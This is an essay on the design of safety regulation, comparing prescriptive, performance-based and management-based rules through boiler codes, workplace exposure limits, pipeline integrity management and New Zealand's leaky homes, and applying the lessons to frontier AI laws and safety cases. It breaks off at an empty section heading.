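American boiler rules were written under conditions close to the best for prescription. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. In 1905, a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then endorsed a short set of rules, including a limit on the pressure in cast-iron boilers, and ASME produced the first edition of a general code in 1914. Some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and others in the industry thought the code too complicated.

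ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code has become far more complicated since it was first published. According to ASME, the first edition had 114 small pages, and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000 larger ones, with rules for materials, welding, fabrication and inspection. Forty-nine states and every Canadian province have written parts of the code into law.

ASME also updates the code quickly and regularly, with a new edition every two years. A problem that comes up at a random point in the cycle waits an average of one year for the next edition, if the committees can agree on a solution in time. ASME also issues "Code Cases", which allow materials and construction methods that the existing rules do not cover. Pressure vessels probably change slowly, so each edition should fit for a long time. The code is also not purely prescriptive. LRQA, a company that helps manufacturers prepare for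 the code, writes in *Engineering clarity* that the 2025 edition puts more emphasis on "performance-based expectations" in several sections.

Common rules may have made boilers cheaper. Before the national ASME code, states wrote their own rules, and manufacturers struggled to comply with them all. In a slide presentation, the California Department of Industrial Relations says the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after California adopted the code than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost. Growth in demand could explain part of this, but the detailed rule did not stop the industry from expanding.

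There is much less evidence on how the code affected the number of explosions. ASME calls the safety record of vessels built to it "outstanding" but gives no figures. Modern counts include less serious failures, so they are not comparable with counts of explosions from the 1880s. *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), published in the bulletin of the National Board, the boiler inspectors' organisation, counts 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. The leading causes over five years were low water, operator error and poor maintenance. That pattern would make sense if the code had mostly solved the problem of badly built boilers, but better steel and manufacturing could also have produced it.

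Earlier boiler laws show how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. In a draft paper, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) compiled data on explosions and traffic for steamboats on America's western rivers. They found that a federal law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, unlike a weaker law of 1838. But explosions per person-mile had already fallen by about 90 percent between 1825 and 1852. Technology and practice had been improving for decades, and shortly before the 1852 law many boats had adopted a pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while they were docked. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal rules.

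The evidence for inspection is more direct. The Federal Railroad Administration (1999) reports that incidents caused by failures of locomotive boilers and their fittings declined sharply after a 1911 law introduced federal inspection. *Running Out of Steam* (2007), a history of the inspection bureau, concludes that its work greatly reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, though at high cost. These findings support the claim that inspectors can enforce definite requirements, but they do not show what ASME's code achieved.

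### Workplace exposure limits

American limits on chemicals in workplace air are an example of a standard that nobody can repair. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency adopted its limits in 1971, taking about 400 of them from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private professional body. Congress had given OSHA two years to adopt existing standards by a shortened procedure and expected the agency to keep improving them.

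In 1989, OSHA tried to bring its exposure limits up to date in a single rule, using the hygienists' 1987–88 list to choose the chemicals. The rule lowered the limits for 212 substances and added limits for 164 others. The agency estimated that the changes would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had covered too many substances with too little evidence on each. Unions also sued because they thought several limits were too weak.

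The challengers disputed only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down all 428. It held that OSHA had not adequately shown, for each chemical, that the old limit left a significant risk or that the new one would reduce that risk as far as feasible. The court also wanted evidence that each affected industry could meet the new limits and afford to do so. It refused a rehearing that October (OSHA, 1993).

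OSHA then tried a smaller update. In 1995, it began with 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20, and chose seven for detailed study. After several years, it decided not to issue a rule, in part because exposure to some of the chemicals had already fallen. Some of that drop came from controls that companies had introduced voluntarily, so workplaces can be safer than an outdated limit requires. But in 2014 OSHA still described its limits as "frozen" at their original levels, with few exceptions.

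These limits are closer to performance-based standards than to prescriptive ones, because they specify a result that an instrument can check, the amount of a chemical in the air. So in this pair of cases, the standard that specified materials and welds stayed current, while the one based on results did not. A given dose of a chemical does as much damage now as it did in 1971, but the old limits mostly reflected immediate effects, and researchers had since learned more about chronic illness at lower exposures. A numerical limit can therefore go out of date as knowledge of the harm grows, as the sulfur cap also did.

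The two cases differ in too many ways to show which kind of standard is better. ASME's committees can revise a private code by agreement, while OSHA has to defend a binding rule in court. A comparison within the second case is more useful because OSHA's limits and the hygienists' limits started out as largely the same numbers. The hygienists' private body could revise its list, but the government could not easily revise the copy it had written into law.

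Slow amendment could also be a problem for the boiler code wherever a legislature adopts it. California's first order, for example, adopted the 1914 edition by name. If a state does that, a new edition has no legal force there until the state amends its rule, however quickly ASME works. Some people defend slow amendment, since a court that demands evidence for each limit also protects firms from arbitrary ones.

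### Firm rules for frontier AI

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal framework for the most capable AI models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and no outside standard had stopped them. A company can revise such a commitment at will, as Anthropic has repeatedly done, though a revision need not weaken the commitment.

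Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published proposals for federal law. ARI complained that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that most proposals offered principles instead of usable legal text. Some writers want regulators to start with principles and turn them into rules as they learn more, but ARI wants government examiners working from the outset.

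ARI's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI uses "rules-based" to mean that the government should follow clear procedures instead of intervening case by case, not that the law should say how to build a safe model. The plan names no technical safeguard that every developer must install.

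ARI would prescribe methods for reporting and inspection. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it, and publish test results when it releases a model. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Developers would also report on how far AI systems are automating their AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. These reports would rely on figures that examiners can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI-produced work that a person reviews.

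These requirements are easy to check, which is the main advantage of prescription. An examiner can tell from the date on a filing whether it was late, and from the company's logs whether its figures are right. Most of the requirements would also still apply if developers changed how they build models. But a company could file every report on time and still release a dangerous model, so ARI needs a minimum result as well.

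ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards in five areas: mass-casualty weapons and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI systems acting outside human control. The regulator could add areas but not remove them. It could also relax a technical requirement as safety research advances, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below the level of the previous cycle. ARI does not say what that level should be, and leaves the regulator to set it.

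This would stop a developer or a sympathetic regulator from openly lowering the standard. It would be harder to apply when the tests change. Suppose the regulator replaces a test of whether a model answers dangerous chemistry questions with a test of whether it can direct a laboratory robot. The new test may be more realistic, but nobody can compare its scores with the old ones, so a company and an examiner could reasonably disagree about whether the margin of safety has fallen.

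ARI expects its standards to go out of date, so the regulator would review them and the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, and the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI does not specify the length of the cycle, which greatly affects how much of the time a standard is out of date. If a standard for AI models fits for nine months, a 30-month revision process leaves it out of date at least 77 percent of the time, and a six-month process at least 40 percent.

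For urgent dangers, senior officials could order a developer to immediately stop training or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such an order could contain a particular danger much faster than rulemaking, but the outdated standard would still need amending.

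A fixed cycle may also fail if the regulator cannot defend its revisions in court. Congress wanted OSHA to keep improving its exposure limits too, and OSHA had far more evidence about chemicals than any regulator has about AI catastrophes. If courts demanded the kind of proof they required from OSHA for each change to an AI standard, the first edition might stay in force for most of the nine years. Congress could reduce that risk by setting deadlines and stating in the law how much evidence the regulator needs to raise a standard.

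## The case for regulating how firms manage risk, and the pipeline record

A regulator that can neither measure the result it wants nor keep a list of methods up to date can still order each firm to look for its own hazards and control them. Of two plants that make the same solvent, one might stand on a flood plain and the other might have a forty-year-old reactor with a valve that sticks in cold weather. A national rule for solvent plants would probably cover neither problem, but the people who run each plant know about them or could find out.

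A management requirement may well last when the technology changes, because it specifies no device or level of safety. If a plant buys a new kind of reactor, the firm has to analyse the new reactor's hazards, and nobody needs to amend the rule. But the requirement works only if the firm takes the analysis seriously, which a legal obligation doesn't guarantee.

### When to leave the plan to the firm

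Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into three stages: planning, acting and producing results. Management requirements target the planning, prescriptive standards target the actions, and performance-based standards target the results. The best choice depends on how much it costs the regulator to measure results and how alike the regulated firms are. Firms count as alike only if most of them work in similar ways and their technology stays much the same over time.

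| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator can measure the result cheaply** | Prescriptive or performance-based standard | Performance-based standard |
| **The regulator cannot measure the result cheaply** | Prescriptive standard | Management requirement |

Food processing shows why a regulator might settle on a management requirement. Inspectors used to judge meat by sight and smell, which don't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some products have to leave the plant before the results arrive. Regulators also couldn't easily prescribe one safe process, because even two fruit juice makers use different ingredients, equipment and buildings. In the 1990s, American food regulators therefore began requiring processors to work out where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point, monitor it, and record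 what they did when something went wrong.

If nobody can measure results well enough to enforce a performance-based standard, it is also hard to tell whether firms' plans are working. Coglianese and Lazer accept that the benefits of planning are only potential, and depend on whether the regulator can get firms to plan for the public's interests as well as their own.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

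Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after planning. Without a rule, it will plan if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. When both conditions hold, the government doesn't need to regulate.

Firms sometimes see planning as a waste of money even when it would reveal changes that pay for themselves. In those cases, the government only needs to make them plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires large users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but does not require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they identified. That is encouraging, although the facilities were reporting on themselves and may have implemented only the cheapest projects.

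The harder case is a precaution that helps the public but costs the firm money. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study will reveal a saving worth $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so a $50,000 study is worth doing. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will uncover a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the firm has a reason to skip the study. Coglianese and Lazer use this kind of arithmetic to show that requiring firms only to act on what a study finds can discourage them from doing one. The regulator usually has to require both the planning and the follow-through, and has to check that the firm searched honestly.

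Early experience with the food rules was poor on this point. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and in about half of those visits the production line was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan.

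### Leashes instead of guardrails

AI seems to fit the conditions for a management requirement well. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that fixed barriers suit a road because engineers know where the road goes, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to know where to put them. The same kind of model might screen X-rays, recommend videos or steer a car, and the harm differs in each case. Models also differ in design, data and training, and developers keep changing all three.

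Coglianese and Crum's example of a barrier in the wrong place is a ban on using race as a variable in an AI system. The system may still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may keep the developer from checking for the problem. They would instead have each firm identify what could go wrong with its system, test for it, keep records, monitor the system in use and submit to audits. They call this a leash because it leaves room to move but works only while somebody holds the other end. Firms with a bad record would face stricter requirements, such as having the regulator approve their plans.

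The leash allows some fixed rules. Coglianese and Crum would accept a rule requiring chatbots to give crisis line details when someone asks for help with self-harm. They also think the brakes in a driver-assistance system should pass the same test as any other brakes. They object to relying mainly on such rules for a technology with so many uses.

The evidence cited from other fields is more favourable than the results of the early food inspections. Toxic air pollution fell in states that adopted pollution-planning laws, and foodborne illness fell after juice makers came under the food-planning rule. But both harms happen often enough to count, so we can't infer much from these results about catastrophes, which are rare.

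The argument from variety is also weaker for the most capable models than for AI in general. Thousands of firms use AI, but only a handful develop frontier models, and their systems are broadly similar. A regulator could plausibly get to know all of these developers. The case for a management requirement there rests on the speed of change and the difficulty of measuring catastrophic risk. It also depends on the developer understanding its product better than an outsider could. The developer surely does, but it often can't explain why its model behaves as it does, whereas a pipeline company can dig up a pipe and inspect it.

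### How integrity management works

American pipelines offer a long test of this approach under conditions close to the ones that favour it. The federal safety rules date from the 1970s and drew heavily on industry's existing standards. Many of the rules are very specific. For example, copper pipe in a gas main must have walls at least 0.065 inches thick, and operators of oil pipelines must inspect their main valves at least twice a year.

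After several major pipeline failures in the 1990s, regulators concluded that specific rules were not enough. Their analysis, which the Transportation Research Board quotes, attributed many accidents to combinations of causes, such as old damage from digging together with a faulty control system and an operator's mistake. A rule aimed at one cause may not prevent such an accident, and no regulator could list every combination. Pipelines also vary widely. Some gas systems still contain iron pipe from the early 1900s, and one long line may cross wet clay, desert and a city. British and Norwegian regulators had already added similar risk-management requirements to their rules for offshore oil.

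The regulators kept the detailed rules because some causes of failure are common to most pipelines and have well-known remedies. Nearly every steel pipe can corrode, and a low electrical current protects against external corrosion in most soils. Regulators intended the new requirement to address what those rules missed. The first version, for large lines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids, appeared on 1 December 2000, according to a ten-year review by the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which now regulates pipelines. In 2003 regulators extended the approach to gas transmission lines, which carry gas over long distances, and in 2006 Congress ordered them to extend it to the local networks that supply homes.

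An operator starts by working out which parts of its system run through or could affect a high-consequence area, where a failure would do the most harm. For oil lines, these areas include towns, sources of drinking water and sensitive habitats. For gas lines, one method uses a formula for how far serious harm from an explosion might reach:

*r* = 0.69 × *d* × √*p*

Here *r* is the radius in feet, *d* the pipe's diameter in inches and *p* its maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. A 30-inch line at 400 pounds per square inch has a radius of 0.69 × 30 × 20, or 414 feet. If a circle of that radius around any point on the line includes 20 or more occupied buildings, the area counts as high-consequence. The number 0.69 applies to natural gas and other gases need different numbers, so even a management requirement can contain details that depend on the technology.

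The operator then identifies the threats to each segment of pipe in those areas. One segment might have a weak coating and lie in damp soil, while another might cross a slope that could slide. This step requires good records of the pipe's material, installation date and past problems.

The operator next assesses the pipe's condition. It can send an instrument through the line to look for cracks and thin walls, fill the line with water and raise the pressure to see whether it holds, or survey the line from above ground and dig where the readings look suspicious. Each method finds some defects and misses others. PHMSA's *Overview* explains that the operator must base its choice on the most significant threats to the segment, so a mistake about the threats can lead to the wrong inspection.

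If the assessment finds a dangerous defect, the operator must repair it by a deadline that depends on its severity. On an oil line, corrosion through more than 80 percent of the wall's thickness requires immediate action, while the operator may have 60 or 180 days to repair lesser defects. The operator then assesses the pipe again, generally within five years for oil lines and seven for gas. It must also periodically evaluate and improve the whole program.

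The repair deadlines and inspection intervals are ordinary prescriptive rules. The operator's main freedom is to judge which threats matter and choose how to look for them.

### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a gas transmission line owned by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) ruptured under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and damaged more than 100 homes. PG&E had an integrity management plan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, noted in its recommendations that California's utilities commission had audited the plan in 2005, with PHMSA's help, and again in 2010.

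The board's accident report traced the rupture to a badly welded lengthwise seam in pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records described the pipe as seamless. Its plan gave little weight to manufacturing defects, left out seam cracks that workers had found earlier on the same line, and led to a type of inspection that could not detect a bad seam. PG&E could therefore carry out each later step on schedule and still miss the flaw. The board also found that the company's reviews of its own program were superficial and had led to no improvements.

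A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect. Federal rules had required such tests for new gas lines since 1970 but exempted lines already in the ground, and the board named that exemption as a contributing cause. So the detailed rules also failed at San Bruno, though for the simpler reason that they did not require the test for that pipe.

Defenders of integrity management can fairly blame PG&E's poor execution, since a company that checked its records and treated old seams as a serious risk might have found the flaw. But two audits did not prevent the accident. If a rule works only when firms carry it out well, inspectors must be able to tell when they don't. San Bruno was not the only such case. The Transportation Research Board reports that three NTSB investigations of severe pipeline accidents from 2010 onward found deficiencies in the operators' programs.

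### Whether pipelines became safer

Neither one accident nor a short run of them can settle whether a national program works. Suppose pipeline disasters happen at random, on average once every five years, and a new rule cuts the rate in half. There would still be a 26 percent chance of two or more disasters over the next ten years, and people would probably conclude that the rule had failed. If the rule had no effect, there would be a 41 percent chance of one disaster or none, and its supporters might claim success. This is why the Transportation Research Board committee warned that accident figures might never prove that such a program works.

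Smaller failures are common enough to count. From 2006 to 2015, American pipelines averaged 280 reported failures a year that caused deaths, injuries, fires or significant damage, including 33 that killed or hospitalized someone. But most of the 280 were slow leaks, and a program could reduce leaks without preventing many ruptures.

After San Bruno, the Department of Transportation reviewed integrity management at the NTSB's request. A senior official from PHMSA's own safety office, who presumably did not want to embarrass the agency, led the review. The department dates the review to 2013 but did not release it until April 2016. The review found no clear evidence of the safety gains that regulators had expected, particularly for gas transmission lines. It attributed the improvements that had occurred to other rules, especially those requiring operators to run programs that prevent digging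 damage.

This is the most damaging finding in the pipeline record, but it does not prove that the program did nothing. The review attached many qualifications to its statistics, and the Transportation Research Board committee did not check them. Integrity management also covers the places where people live and dig, so lines under the program may face more threats than those outside it. The comparison would be much easier if pipelines had been assigned to the rule at random.

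The review's account of how the program operated is more useful than its statistics. The Department of Transportation's *Integrity Management Program*, an official summary, reports that inspectors found compliance harder to judge than under fixed rules, and that the industry's risk-ranking models were generally inadequate. Some operators might adopt the program's principles without putting them into practice. PHMSA still considered the approach sound, and responded by proposing the first major overhaul of the requirements since they began.

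In 2015, the NTSB published a study of gas transmission lines in high-consequence areas, using national incident data and its investigations of three accidents. The rate of significant incidents on gas transmission lines had risen gradually from 1994 to 2004 and levelled off after the program began. Failures from corrosion and from faulty pipe or welds stayed low, as one would hope from a program built around inspecting pipe. But the board found no evidence that the total number of incidents in high-consequence areas had declined. It also found that many operators lacked the expertise to combine engineering, records, statistics and risk analysis, as the rule calls for.

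The levelling-off after a decade of increase could be a benefit of the program, or it could have happened anyway, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study better supports the narrower claim that the program helped control the defects that inspections are good at finding.

An early assessment by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Natural Gas Pipeline Safety* (2006), concluded that integrity management benefited public safety but called for more consistent performance measures. Gas transmission accidents had killed about three people a year over the previous decade, too few to judge the program by deaths alone. Six years later, the Transportation Department's own auditors were more critical. PHMSA had a growing backlog of inspections, and the Office of Inspector General's *Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Operators' Integrity Management Programs Need More Rigorous PHMSA Oversight* (2012) concluded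 that the agency's oversight was not rigorous enough.

In 2021, more than twenty years after the first integrity management rule, PHMSA still had to work out how to tell whether a revision to its rules had succeeded. Its 2019 amendments to the oil pipeline rules extended some safety requirements beyond high-consequence areas and modified the integrity management rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PHMSA needs to develop 2019 Final Rule performance measures*. The GAO recommended that PHMSA develop measures of whether the amendments were achieving the agency's goals. PHMSA agreed, according to Anchondo's *Feds falling short on pipeline safety* (2021).

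The difficulty arose partly because operators held much of the useful information. A regulator could learn a lot from near misses and inspection results, which are far more common than disasters. But operators worried that the data could expose them to lawsuits, which reportedly kept them from sharing it with each other or the government. In 2016, Congress mandated a working group to look for solutions.

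### The rules grow more detailed

Integrity management was durable in one respect. Regulators applied much the same approach to oil lines, gas lines and local networks, whose pipes and instruments varied widely in age, and did not propose a major overhaul of the requirements for more than a decade. The record contains no evidence that a new kind of pipe or sensor made the approach obsolete.

When regulators did propose changes, it was mostly because too many operators were doing the work badly. The proposals specified how operators should validate their risk models and which defects they should repair first, and some in the industry complained that the rules were becoming prescriptive. Regulators had given operators more responsibility in response to disasters in the 1990s, but the disasters of 2010 led to calls for more specific rules. Canadian officials told the Transportation Research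 Board committee that major accidents in Canada had the same effect on public opinion.

Small operators pushed the rules in the same direction. Many local gas systems have only a few hundred or a few thousand customers and nobody on staff who can build a risk model. PHMSA supported software that produces a plan from an operator's answers to a series of questions. State inspectors, who do most of the checking, received an 11-page form for confirming that the right documents existed, while the manual for examining large transmission companies was 132 pages. The software and the short form are sensible given limited staff, but they turn a duty to think about risk back into a checklist.

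Regulation of offshore drilling followed a similar path. Since the mid-1990s, American regulators had encouraged oil companies to adopt safety management programs, and in 2006 they proposed requiring them. They finished the rule in October 2010, about six months after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission later concluded that hundreds of pages of technical requirements could not adequately address the risks of the industry's new methods.

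The offshore rule requires companies to analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, plan for changes, train workers and investigate incidents. Unlike the original pipeline rule, it also requires audits by accredited outside auditors. That should help, though the centre that accredits them belongs to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. Regulators kept the technical requirements in force alongside the rule, as they had done with pipelines.

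### Publish a framework and follow it

The new state laws on frontier AI are mostly management requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers whose models exceed a compute threshold to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. It must also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally.

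SB 53 lets the developer decide what those policies contain, including where a capability threshold lies and how good a safeguard must be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Illinois' SB 315 adds audits. A company that already publishes a framework, or reports such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, has much of the paperwork these laws require.

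These laws give legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the reason. Under such a law, the imaginary chemical company that quietly added "where appropriate" to its website would have to publish and explain that change.

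But a law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to delay any release until outside testers have had two months with the model. The developer could abandon a voluntary promise under pressure and suffer some embarrassment, but if the promise would be binding, it may prefer to write only that it will "consider the results of external testing". The firm Coglianese and Lazer describe avoided a study for much the same reason, because finding a hazard would oblige the firm to fix it.

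An audit helps with only part of this problem. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, and can catch a company that skipped a test or ignored a threshold. But a company with a weak framework may still pass easily. Meat inspectors had the same problem when they could check that a plant followed its plan but could not judge the plan itself. To address weak frameworks, an auditor needs the authority to call one inadequate and enough expertise for the company to take that judgment seriously.

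### Safety cases

A safety case requires more of a firm than a framework does. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator can reject it.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with extensive knowledge of biology. In its safety case, the developer might claim that the model will not substantially help anyone make a biological weapon. It could use test results to argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If the model has that knowledge, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards will prevent people from accessing it, and show how long expert attackers tried and failed to do so. A reviewer could then ask whether the testers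 were good enough, or whether someone could steal the model and remove the safeguards. Developers can keep using this form of argument even if the way they build models changes completely, although they need new evidence each time.

OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases for training concerns an earlier stage than release. Training can itself be dangerous if a model can take actions on a computer while it learns. A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for release, because the model does not exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, from the limits on what the new model can reach, and from the developer's own ability to notice trouble and stop training. If the new model learns to do something earlier models could not, the evidence may be out of date before training ends.

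Safety cases share the main weakness of other management requirements, which is that the firm seeking approval also writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence. A weak assumption can be hard to find in a long document. PG&E's plan relied on a record that wrongly listed a pipe as seamless, and a safety case can rely on a test that misses something a model can do. A reviewer who checks only that each step follows from the last will not catch such errors.

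### Whether the duty lasts because it asks for little

A sceptic could say that management requirements last whether or not they improve safety. A law that tells a company to write a policy and obey it will fit any technology, because the company supplies everything that could become outdated.

The sceptic is right about rules that only require developers to publish and follow a framework. SB 53 would remain in effect if every developer switched to a new way of building AI, but also if every developer adopted a weak framework. ARI complained about this gap in existing laws.

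A rule can demand a great deal without naming a technology. Integrity management rules require pipeline operators to inspect their pipe, repair serious defects by a deadline and inspect it again a few years later. Those duties are expensive, and they have applied to pipes of every age. An AI law could likewise require a developer to test each new model before using it widely, give outside reviewers full access, report failures promptly and stop if the reviewers reject its case that the model is safe. None of these duties depends on how the model works. Whether they protect anyone depends on who reviews the evidence and whether that person has the power to reject it.

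A regulator can also use a management requirement to learn what to prescribe. If ten frameworks and their audits show that one method of protecting model weights works and another keeps failing, the regulator can require the better one and leave the rest to the developers. Pipeline regulators have combined management requirements with prescriptive rules since 2000. The San Bruno pipe's exemption from a pressure test shows the danger of relying on a company's plan when a simple test is available.

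All of this requires skilled people who can work quickly. PHMSA struggled to hire inspectors because the industry paid better, and this problem is likely to be worse in AI. Canada's federal pipeline regulator told the Transportation Research Board committee that it needed nearly a year to audit one company's management programs. Pipelines change slowly enough that such an audit is still useful when it is finished, but an AI developer may have replaced its leading model by then.

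## Building codes and the checking of new methods

If a building code accepts any method that works, somebody has to decide whether a new method works. An inspector can look for a required gap behind a wall's cladding, but if the code requires only that the wall keep out water, the inspector has to predict whether an unfamiliar wall will do so through fifteen years of rain. New Zealand moved from a prescriptive code to a performance-based one in the early 1990s, and over the next decade builders put up tens of thousands of houses that leaked.

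### New Zealand's leaking houses

Until the late 1980s, local councils prescribed building methods in their by-laws, which varied between councils. Easton (2010), in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, recalls that the inspectors were typically retired builders who knew the trade well. But the industry had complained of heavy-handed rules since the late 1970s, and a 1986 review also concluded that the system was expensive and left little room for cheaper methods.

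The Building Act 1991 led to a single national code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. The economist Brent Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government hoped to raise productivity by making it easier to innovate. The code specified the results a building had to achieve. The structure had to last 50 years and the cladding 15, and walls and roofs had to keep out water. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a published method that counted as meeting the code without further proof. Anyone could instead propose an "alternative solution" and support it with tests, expert advice or a comparison with approved documents.

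The Act also let an owner hire a private certifier instead of using the council, which had to accept the certifier's certificate. The political scientist Peter May (2004) points out in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that, unlike most building law, the Act set no requirements for inspections during construction. A new Building Industry Authority, funded by fees on building applications, approved the certifiers and drew up the acceptable solutions.

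In the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand, especially in cities with expensive land, because a house without eaves can fill more of its plot. Builders fixed a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene to a timber frame, often with no gap behind it. From 1995 the frame was often untreated pine. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind often drives its heavy rain into cracks and joints. Water that got behind the skin could not drain away, and the frame rotted.

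These changes were not designed to work together. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, describe a series of separate decisions that each removed one of a house's defences against damp. Eaves keep rain off a wall, a gap behind the cladding lets water out, and treated timber resists rot for longer. The people who made these decisions relied on expectations rather than evidence about water. Even those who warned about a particular change did not foresee the combined effect.

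Symptoms appeared from the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national scandal only in 2002. That February, the Authority appointed a group to investigate. The group's Hunn report criticised the code for covering little about moisture from outside, and found no approved methods for keeping buildings weathertight. It also found that the system for certifying branded products such as cladding was poor, as was inspection by councils and private certifiers. Certifiers could not legally work without insurance, and many closed after insurers stopped covering them.

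Decay is still being found. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes 61 Auckland townhouses built around 2000 that were found in 2024 to have defects throughout. Private inspectors acting for the council had missed badly fitted flashings, the strips that carry water away from joints. One unit had sold for $850,000, and the next sale brought about $420,000.

### From NZ$11 billion to NZ$47 billion

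In 2002 and 2003, newspapers and official reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes might leak. The accountancy firm PwC made a much more thorough estimate for the government in July 2009. It put the number of leaking homes from 1992 to 2008 at between 22,000 and 89,000, and took 42,000 as the consensus figure. Repairing those homes would cost $11.3 billion in 2008 New Zealand dollars, including legal and other expenses.

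An expert panel that included representatives of homeowners and building surveyors preferred the top of the range, which put the cost at almost $23 billion. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that PwC's study called this "the extreme view". In 2010, Easton cited estimates of up to $33 billion.

The largest figure, $47 billion, comes from the journalist Peter Dyer, author of the 2019 book *Rottenomics*. A second government report, which officials never released, had estimated about 174,000 leaking homes but no cost. Dyer multiplied that number by PwC's cost per home, as he explained in 1News' *Rottenomics author says leaky buildings saga has cost New Zealand $47 billion* (2019).

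| Estimate | Leaking homes | Total cost (NZ$) | Cost per home (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC's consensus figure | 42,000 | 11.3 billion | 269,000 |
| Expert panel | 89,000 | almost 23 billion | about 258,000 |
| Highest figure cited by Easton | 110,000 | 33 billion | 300,000 |
| Dyer | 174,000 | about 47 billion | about 270,000 |

The cost per home is similar in every row, so the dispute is almost entirely about how many homes leak. Dyer acknowledged that the second report used a different method and covered a longer period. His calculation also assumes that the extra homes cost as much to repair as the ones PwC counted, but a wider count probably includes more mild cases. On the other hand, the $47 billion excludes schools and hospitals (RNZ, 2019). The figure is rough, though The Conversation's *NZ's $2.5 billion shoddy building bill* (2026) presents it without qualification as the cost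 of the crisis.

These estimates don't isolate what the change of code cost the country, because some houses would have leaked under the old rules and the new rules may have made other buildings cheaper. Layton tried to allow for this. He converted PwC's figure to 1991 prices and discounted it at 8 percent a year, because costs due later count for less. He then removed three years' worth of leaks that he assumed would have happened anyway and made smaller adjustments for tax and for buildings other than homes. That left about $1.4 billion. New Zealand put up $77.4 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so Layton calculated that an average productivity gain of about 1.8 percent would have covered the loss, leaving aside the harm to people's health.

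That threshold is too low, because Layton discounted the cost of the leaks but not the value of the buildings. If construction was spread evenly over those years, discounting both the same way raises the required gain to about 3.5 percent. The Conversation reports that productivity in residential construction has been flat since the mid-1980s. It might have fallen if the old code had stayed in place, but there is little sign of the gain the reformers hoped for.

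### Whether the code was to blame

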